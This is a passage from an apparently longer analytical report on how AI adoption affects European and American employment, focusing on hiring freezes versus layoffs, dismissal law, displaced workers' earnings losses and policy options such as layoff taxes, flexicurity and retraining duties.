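Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped most hiring in 2023 and said that AI let it manage with fewer people. Its workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to 3,400 two years later, mainly because it didn't replace people who left. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. A company that cuts jobs through attrition has no dismissed workers to reinstate if it reverses course, but it has to train new ones.

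Attrition worked quickly at Klarna because many people left. To shrink by the same amount in two years without dismissals, a company has to lose about 21% of its staff each year. At a bank where 5% leave each year, the same reduction would take about nine years. ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, announced in November 2025 that it would cut 5,200 jobs by 2028, partly by using AI, and expected attrition to provide about half of the reduction. It will need another method for the rest, and every dismissal in the Netherlands requires permission.

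Surveys show that such companies aren't typical of Europe. *Artificial Intelligence: friend or foe for hiring in Europe today?* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), a European Central Bank blog post, analysed a 2025 survey of about 5,000 euro area firms. Firms that used AI were about as likely to be adding staff as firms that didn't. Heavy users were about 4% more likely to be adding staff, mostly because some used AI for research and development.

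Firms that used AI to reduce labour costs, by contrast, hired less and laid off more, but only 15% of the firms using AI gave cost reduction as a reason. The survey question was about whether the workforce had grown or shrunk, so some of what Lebastard and Sondermann call layoffs may have been resignations that firms didn't replace.

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a European Investment Bank working paper, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) also find that AI did not reduce firms' total employment, and that it raised output per worker by 4%. They used data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Successful firms may be more likely both to adopt AI and to grow, so the researchers predicted each European firm's use of AI from AI use at similar American firms.

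Total employment figures can miss a change in who has the jobs. A company that hires ten engineers instead of ten trainees has the same headcount. These studies suggest that European firms had probably not cut many jobs overall by 2025, but they don't rule out losses among young or temporary workers. Firms' use of AI was also still shallow. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reports that 70% of euro area firms used AI in late 2025, but only 7% used it intensively.

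### What happened to temporary workers in Spain

Better evidence that dismissal law shifts job losses onto people with fixed-term contracts comes from the 2008 financial crisis, not AI. Unemployment was around 8% in both France and Spain just before the crisis. By the end of 2009 it had risen to about 10% in France and 19% in Spain.

Almost a third of Spanish employees had temporary contracts, and the gap between the cost of dismissing a permanent employee and that of letting a temporary one go was larger in Spain than in France. *Two-Tier Labour Markets in the Great Recession* (Bentolila, Cahuc, Dolado and Le Barbanchon, 2012) models both labour markets and estimates that Spain could have avoided about 45% of the rise in unemployment if it had had French dismissal law before the crisis.

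The comparison suggests that the harm comes from protecting permanent staff strongly while making temporary contracts easy to use and cheap to end. Firms then keep a group of workers they can let go quickly, whatever the reason for the cuts. The comparison doesn't show that strict protection is always harmful, because French law wasn't lenient either. The estimate depends on a model, and the collapse of Spanish construction explains part of the difference.

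AI may not have the same effect in Spain now, because the country restricted temporary contracts in 2022. An insurer with a claims department of 1,000 people, 250 of them on temporary contracts, could once have cut a quarter of the department by letting those contracts expire. If only 100 are temporary now, it must make the other 150 cuts some other way. It might dismiss permanent staff or hire fewer young people. If it hires fewer young people, the reform will have shifted part of the risk from temporary workers to job applicants.

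### Hiring has also fallen where dismissal is cheap

Young Americans aren't doing well in jobs that AI can do, even though dismissal is easy in the US, which suggests that dismissal law isn't the main cause of weak entry-level hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

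| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All employees in the sample | +6% |
| Most exposed fifth, all ages | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | -11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Less hiring explains the gap, since young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with their work.

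Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but how much of this gap is due to AI is uncertain. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of people in each occupation who have a degree, the gap shrinks to 9 points. When they also control for interest rates and working from home, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so controlling for education could remove part of a real effect.

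The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of their results, adds that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are calculated. A general hiring slowdown would hurt young people most in any case, because they are the ones looking for their first job.

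Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't avoids some of these problems. Hosseini and Lichtinger made this comparison in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using online CVs and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which about 10,400 firms had done by March 2025. In the latest version of the paper, from May 2026, junior employment at these firms was about 9% lower relative to other firms after six quarters, while senior employment showed no such drop.

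Firms that adopted AI cut jobs almost entirely by hiring fewer juniors. Their junior staff also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, though the drop in hiring was much larger. The decline was greatest for juniors from universities of middling prestige and in occupations where AI can do many tasks.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent American graduates didn't rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even when they counted as unemployed people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may become a shop manager, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only 2%.

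### Why American firms stop hiring first

American firms also have reasons to cut hiring before they cut staff. Junior employment started to fall in early 2023, when AI adoption had barely begun, so Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior work and stopped recruiting for it in advance. This makes sense if it is cheaper to hire fewer people now than to lay people off later. Hosseini and Lichtinger built a model in which this happens but couldn't test the idea with their data.

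Under this explanation, dismissal costs matter even in the United States, where large restructurings cost an average of seven months' pay per job in Coatanlem and Coste's data. Layoffs can also damage morale and drive away people the firm wants to keep. If seven months' pay is enough to make a firm freeze hiring, the French average of 38 months should have a stronger effect.

AI may also take over beginners' tasks first, regardless of dismissal law. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in AI adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior jobs. A law firm that no longer needs anyone to summarise documents will recruit fewer trainees even if it can dismiss its senior lawyers at no cost. In Fofanah's simulation, AI likewise reduced human employment through lower hiring at every level of firing cost.

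Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are consistent with this pattern. American employers normally lay off or discharge well over 1.5 million people every month, so the roughly 142,000 AI job cuts that Challenger counted in eleven months would be less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges in that period. Doubling them would not change the overall rate of job loss much.

The same cut in jobs can harm applicants more where fewer people leave their jobs. Suppose a firm with 100 junior employees wants to cut nine of those jobs over 18 months by not replacing everyone who leaves. If 30 leave each year, it would normally hire 45 replacements in that time, so it has to cut hiring by a fifth. If only ten leave each year, it would normally hire 15, so it has to cut hiring by 60%. Strict dismissal law tends to reduce resignations as well as layoffs, so a modest reduction in jobs could shut out most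 of a year's graduates.

### The Danish evidence

Denmark is another test of what happens when dismissal is cheap. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots are particularly useful, including software development, customer support and accounting. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

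Chatbots had no measurable effect on users' earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2%. Most people who saved time spent it on other tasks. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell, as it had in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. The two kinds of workplace also didn't differ in whom they hired or who left.

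The Danish findings are hard to reconcile with the American ones. They may differ partly because the studies define adoption differently. An employer can encourage chatbot use with an email, whereas one that advertises for an AI specialist is probably planning larger changes. A Danish employer could also have stopped recruiting juniors because it expected AI to replace them, before it encouraged anyone to use a chatbot. Comparing workplaces by their chatbot policy would miss that effect.

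The Danish decline may also have had little to do with AI, since higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic could have reduced hiring at all workplaces. Like Henseke's survey, the Danish data predate AI agents that work largely unsupervised. Because Danish firms can dismiss people cheaply, the study can't show how the same chatbots would affect hiring under French or Italian law.

### No direct comparison between countries

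No published study seems to compare how firms in strict and lenient countries divide their AI job cuts between hiring and layoffs. The survey that Lebastard and Sondermann used covers countries with very different dismissal laws, but they controlled for differences between countries to isolate the effect of AI. They could instead compare firms in Italy that use AI to save labour costs with similar firms in a more lenient country, but they would also need to know whether each firm had dismissed people or waited for them to leave.

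The American evidence puts an upper limit on how many job losses dismissal law can shift from employees to applicants. Suppose AI eliminates 100 jobs at an American company, 80 through reduced hiring and 20 through layoffs. If a similar French company also cut 100 jobs but strict law prevented every layoff, the law would shift only 20 losses, because the other 80 would have fallen on applicants anyway. If AI becomes good enough to replace whole departments of experienced people, American companies may make half their cuts through layoffs, and dismissal law could then shift 50 of every 100 losses.

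The French company might also cut fewer than 100 jobs. If it cuts 85, all through reduced hiring, the law has saved 20 employees' jobs, and five more applicants go unhired. That is much better for workers than if each job saved meant one fewer hire. Telling the two outcomes apart requires data on both the total number of jobs cut and the split between dismissals and reduced hiring.

Researchers could also look at experienced temporary workers. In the United States, employment of experienced people has held up in occupations exposed to AI. If AI mainly takes over beginners' tasks, a French accountant with 15 years' experience and a fixed-term contract should be about as safe as a permanent colleague of the same age. If dismissal law determines who loses their job, the fixed-term accountant will leave when the contract ends and the permanent colleague will stay.

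## When slowing displacement helps workers

Postponing a dismissal helps a worker only if losing the job later does less harm than losing it now. A claims handler two years from retirement gains a great deal from a two-year delay. A 40-year-old colleague keeps earning for two more years, but may then face the same job search at 42. The case for delay also depends on how much workers lose when their jobs disappear.

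### What workers lose after a mass layoff

*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) compared workers in seven European countries who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who didn't. Everyone in the sample was 50 or younger and had at least three years' service at a workplace with at least 50 staff. The job losses happened between 1983 and 2019, before generative AI.

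In Denmark and Sweden, displaced workers' earnings were about 20% lower a year after the layoff and 10% lower after five years. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, they were about 40% lower after one year and 30% lower after five. Austria was in between, and France was closer to Scandinavia. Much of the difference comes from people who stopped working. After five years, displaced workers in the three southern countries were about 20 percentage points more likely to be out of work than the comparison group, compared with about 5 points in Denmark, Sweden and France. Among those who found work, daily pay was 4% lower in Denmark and 17% lower in Spain.

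If the loss shrinks steadily between the first and fifth years, it adds up to about 9 months' pay in Scandinavia and 21 months' pay in southern Europe. Bertheau and colleagues followed workers for only five years, so these totals may be too low. If the fifth-year gap lasted another 15 years, the totals would rise to 27 and 75 months' pay, ignoring interest.

### How high a dismissal cost should be

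These losses suggest a benchmark for dismissal law. In the earlier example, a firm replaces a worker once the yearly saving, w − c, reaches (r + q)F, where r is the interest rate, q the quit rate and F the dismissal cost. If the dismissal also costs the worker L in lost earnings, then by the same reasoning the best date for the firm and the worker together is when w − c reaches (r + q)L. The firm will choose that date if F equals L.

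If AI costs fall 30% a year, a worker's loss of 9 months' pay justifies waiting about four months, and a loss of 21 months' pay justifies waiting about ten. By this measure, the average French restructuring cost of 38 months' pay looks too high, unless workers' losses last much longer than five years. The translator's maximum of 12.5 months' pay in France looks reasonable. Severance pay is also better than procedure by this measure, because the worker receives the severance pay but gains nothing from the firm's legal bills.

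It leaves out two things that could justify a longer delay. Workers may need money most just after losing their jobs, and one person's dismissal may make it harder for others to find work. Economists have modelled each.

### A model in which firms automate too fast

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models two occupations, only one of which firms can automate. Automation lowers wages in that occupation and raises them in the other, because the two kinds of work complement each other. Workers in the first occupation want to switch, but opportunities arrive at random and switching can involve a spell of unemployment or retraining. Switching also permanently lowers their productivity, by 18% in the version fitted to American data. Their income therefore drops at first and partly recovers later.

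A displaced worker who expects to earn more later would like to borrow against those earnings, but few lenders will accept a job that doesn't exist yet as security. Suppose faster automation cuts a worker's income by 10,000 this year and raises it by 12,000 in five years. At a 2% interest rate, the later gain is worth about 10,900 today, so the change looks worthwhile. A worker who has run out of savings and is willing to borrow at 20% values the same gain at about 4,800. Firms use the market interest rate and ignore the worker's shortage of cash, so they automate too much too early.

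In the basic model, combining a tax on automation with a measure that slows movement between occupations can make displaced workers better off without making anyone worse off. Beraja and Zorzi argue that a government should slow automation even if it cares only about efficiency, not equality.

The version of the model fitted to the American economy since 1980 includes only the tax on automation investment. The best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% over a decade and then fades to zero. With this tax, half of the automation takes 22 years to complete instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

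The result depends on workers being unable to borrow and the government being unable to make up the difference with payments. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that giving workers whose jobs are automated the same benefit through wage supplements would take about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion. They also note that language AI tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily, so the argument is weaker for a lawyer than for a cashier. But slowing automation is worth more when wages diverge faster than they did after 1980, as could happen with office AI.

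Nobody in the model is dismissed; workers leave the automated occupation because its pay falls. The model therefore supports slowing automation but does not test dismissal law. Beraja and Zorzi do suggest severance pay as an alternative to the tax, with the advantage that it reaches workers just when they are short of money. However, the best tax in the model is temporary, whereas dismissal law has no end date.

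### When many workers need new jobs at once

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on limits to borrowing. In this model, from November 2026, AI eventually takes over 35% of work however fast firms adopt it, and a tenth of that shift has already happened. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path.

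Displaced workers queue for retraining and other routes into new work. When the queue is short, they get through it in nine or ten months on average, based on American training records. But the system can handle at most 2.6% of the workforce a year. Displacement peaks at that rate on the slow path and at 8.75% a year on the fast path, where the queue grows and everyone in it waits longer. Those who get through start their new jobs at about the same time, which holds down wages in those jobs. As waiting becomes less attractive, more people retire early or claim disability benefits instead.

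On the slow path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% on the fast path. Nearly a third of the workforce is displaced in both cases, so the difference is almost 6% of all workers.

Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward. Levy Yeyati estimates that faster adoption is better overall only if AI's remaining productivity gain is at least 7.2%, or 12% if the free time of people who stop working is given no value. 2024 estimates by OECD researchers imply gains of about 4% to 9% over ten years. The true gain may be larger because AI has improved so much since then, but better AI would probably also take over more work. If it took over 45% instead of 35%, the required gain would rise from 7.2% to 9.9%.

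Even a firm that fully compensates its own workers would ignore the cost of a dismissal to the other people in the queue. At the peak of the slow path, one more dismissal costs them about 21 months of average pay, valued at the time of the dismissal. Five years later, the cost is about 9 months' pay. The dismissed worker also loses about 20 months' pay, so the total at the peak is roughly 40 months' pay, close to the average cost of a French restructuring.

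That comparison depends heavily on how many people the system can handle. Nobody has measured this capacity, so Levy Yeyati assumes a figure, and doubling it cuts the cost to others by three-quarters. In a country with as many vacancies as Japan, there may be hardly any queue.

### Moving the wave or flattening it

Spreading displacement over more years is better in both models, but a dismissal cost doesn't necessarily spread it. In the worked example, French firms wait 1.8 years and then have a reason to dismiss everyone who does the same job. If all firms faced the same dismissal cost and AI prices, the dismissals would come later but be almost as concentrated. Only the one in six workers who had already left would avoid dismissal.

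The extra time shortens the queue only if someone uses it, for example if the government trains more instructors or the worker takes an evening course. Severance pay that rises with service spreads dismissals out somewhat, because firms replace recent recruits first. But a delay of one or two years is small compared with the ten-year difference between Levy Yeyati's two paths.

### What delay costs

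The French firm in the example forgoes about 28,000 in savings per worker while it waits. If the worker finds a similar job right after the dismissal, the delay has achieved little. It could even do harm, because some employers prefer younger applicants and the worker is now nearly two years older.

Zhou, who won his case in Hangzhou, is 35, which many Chinese technology companies consider too old, according to Michigan Public. His lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, describes him as anxious about his career and under heavy family and financial pressure, according to The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026). The Huxiu column reported that he still had no suitable job in October 2026, 21 months after his dismissal. On the more likely reading of the figures, he received about 21 months' pay, which roughly covered his lost salary up to then. But the money didn't retrain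 him or make employers more willing to hire someone his age, and it won't cover the months that follow.

Delay can also come at the expense of applicants, if firms keep their existing staff by freezing recruitment.

A third drawback is that firms in countries with cheaper dismissal can gain a competitive advantage. When the German firm in the example replaces a worker, a rival already using AI is saving 23,250 a year on the same job. If a tenth of the German firm's staff do such jobs, its labour costs are about 4% higher than the rival's, which most firms could survive for a year. If all its staff do, its labour costs are about 63% higher, and customers may leave before the firm adapts. Its workers would then lose their jobs anyway, perhaps with less severance pay because the firm is insolvent.

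Canton found that fewer firms use AI where collective dismissal law is strict, which gives this concern some support. Coatanlem and Coste see a larger danger for innovation, because technology projects often fail and a company that must pay 31 months' salary for each job it cuts when a project closes will start fewer of them. In their data, business research spending on technology and biotechnology ranges from 0.1% of GDP in Italy to 3% in Switzerland, where restructuring costs only two to three months' pay. Switzerland also has a large, long-established pharmaceutical industry, so dismissal costs explain at most part of that gap.

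### Four other tools

Governments could replace or supplement parts of dismissal law with measures that divide the cost differently. The table applies four options to the worked example, with AI costs falling 30% a year. The layoff tax calculation assumes that the worker draws benefits of 60% of pay for nine months. The retraining duty calculation assumes six months of training on full pay and a course that costs two months' pay.

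| Tool | Who pays | Dismissal cost (months' pay) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff tax equal to unemployment benefits | The firm that dismisses | 5.4 | 2 |
| Danish-style dismissal and benefits | Mostly taxpayers | 3.3 | 1 |
| German high earner, cost cut from 31 months to the American level | The worker | 7 | 3 (previously 16) |
| Retraining duty with no other dismissal cost | The employer | 8 | 4 |

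### A layoff tax that pays for benefits

*Contours of Employment Protection Reform* (Blanchard and Tirole, 2003) notes that French firms financed unemployment benefits through payroll taxes, so a firm that dismissed half its staff paid no more per employee than one that dismissed nobody. The paper proposes charging firms for the benefits their former workers receive and cutting payroll taxes in return. If a firm was willing to pay, judges would no longer question its decision to dismiss workers. A Chinese or Spanish court would then not need to decide whether AI is a valid reason for dismissal.

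*The joint design of unemployment insurance and employment protection. A first pass* (Blanchard and Tirole, 2006) shows formally that, in the simplest case, the best layoff tax equals the benefits paid. This case assumes that workers dislike risk, firms don't, and an agency can insure the unemployed fully without weakening their search for work. In reality, benefits have to stay below wages so that people keep looking for jobs. Workers therefore bear part of the loss, and the tax should be higher than the benefits so that firms take that loss into account. The two months' delay in the table is thus a minimum.

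Blanchard and Tirole would keep some severance pay to compensate workers for the harm of job loss itself, including lost friendships, poorer health and lower self-esteem. They think this harm grows with seniority, so severance pay should too. But it shouldn't rise too steeply, or firms will dismiss people in mid-career to avoid the larger payment, much as French employers once did just before the two-year mark.

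A tax on profits would not have the same effect. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which also models firms that automate too much, shows that a proportional profit tax leaves their decisions unchanged, because a firm that keeps three-quarters of every saving still prefers the larger saving. The revenue can still reduce the problem if it pays for insurance against displacement. The Star reports that Liu Qingfeng, a technology entrepreneur and member of China's National People's Congress, has proposed such insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It would affect firms' decisions only if those that dismiss people paid more into it.

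The case for a layoff tax is mainly theoretical, although the United States already charges higher payroll taxes to firms that have laid off more workers. The tax's main weakness is that firms can avoid it by not hiring. In Fofanah's simulation, AI reduced employment most when firms dismissed nobody, and this held even when each AI system applied for one job per period instead of five. The accompanying cut in payroll taxes would help, because it would make new employees cheaper relative to AI.

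### Easy dismissal with generous support

Flexicurity is the Danish combination of cheap dismissal, generous unemployment benefits and public help with retraining and finding work. It hardly delays AI substitution, but aims to reduce the harm to workers afterwards. The best evidence for it is the small earnings losses after job loss in Denmark. VATT's *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss* (2022), a press release from a Finnish research institute about a study it was involved in, says such policies could narrow the gap in earnings losses between countries.

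Displaced workers in Denmark have small earnings losses, but easy dismissal may not be the reason. Losses were just as small in Sweden, where restructuring costs about three times as much, and not much larger in France, where it costs more than ten times as much. Benefits, training and the number of vacancies probably matter more. A country that made dismissal as easy as it is in Denmark without changing anything else could end up with as many layoffs as Denmark and earnings losses as large as Spain's.

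Flexicurity might also work less well in a large wave of AI dismissals. In most of the countries that Bertheau and colleagues studied, mass layoffs affected around 2% of the workers in their samples each year, compared with 8.75% of the whole workforce at the peak of Levy Yeyati's fast path. Training courses that can keep up with the lower rate may have long waiting lists at the higher one.

### Less protection for high earners

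Coatanlem and Coste want to relax dismissal law only for high earners, so that companies can close failed projects more cheaply while most workers keep their protection. They report that Danish firms' research spending rose sharply after Denmark adopted flexicurity. They also simulated 4,200 firms using 20 years of revenue data and found that high restructuring costs hurt profits much more in technology than in mature industries. Neither result shows the effect of a reform limited to high earners, and other changes could have raised Danish research spending.

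The proposal could speed up AI substitution considerably. Suppose a German engineer earns 180,000 a year and AI could do the job for 120,000, saving the firm 60,000 a year. If dismissal costs 31 months' pay, or 465,000, the firm needs to save almost 70,000 a year to justify it, so it waits. If dismissal costs seven months' pay, the firm needs to save less than 16,000 a year, so it dismisses the engineer immediately.

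Beraja and Zorzi's model offers some support for giving high earners less protection against dismissal, since they can more easily live on savings or borrow while they look for work. But language models can do much of what well-paid office workers do, so the reform would remove protection from many of the people most exposed to AI. A high salary also does little to protect someone with a mortgage whose whole profession is shrinking. China already has a mild version of this policy, which caps severance pay for people who earn more than three times the local average.

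### A duty to retrain before dismissing

Some countries already require training before certain dismissals, and reformers want to extend this requirement to dismissals caused by AI. Presutto has proposed a retraining duty for Italy, and Michigan Public reports that Judge Chen in Guangzhou said companies should offer other posts or training before ending a contract. The employer pays for the training, which makes dismissal more expensive. If the training succeeds and the employer has a vacancy, no dismissal is necessary.

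Levy Yeyati cites recent research suggesting that formal training can help workers exposed to AI move into other jobs. This research supports training but doesn't show that employers should have to provide it. Employers tend to train people for their own vacancies, and a translation agency that is replacing its translators may have none. Those translators would gain more from a course in skills that other employers need, even if the agency would rather not pay for it.

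The duty to retrain staff would also be hardest to fulfil when workers needed it most. If thousands of employers had to retrain their staff in the same year, they would compete for the same instructors and places, and some would book whatever course was available to satisfy a judge. The duty would shorten the wait for training only if employers created new places instead of filling those that displaced workers already needed.
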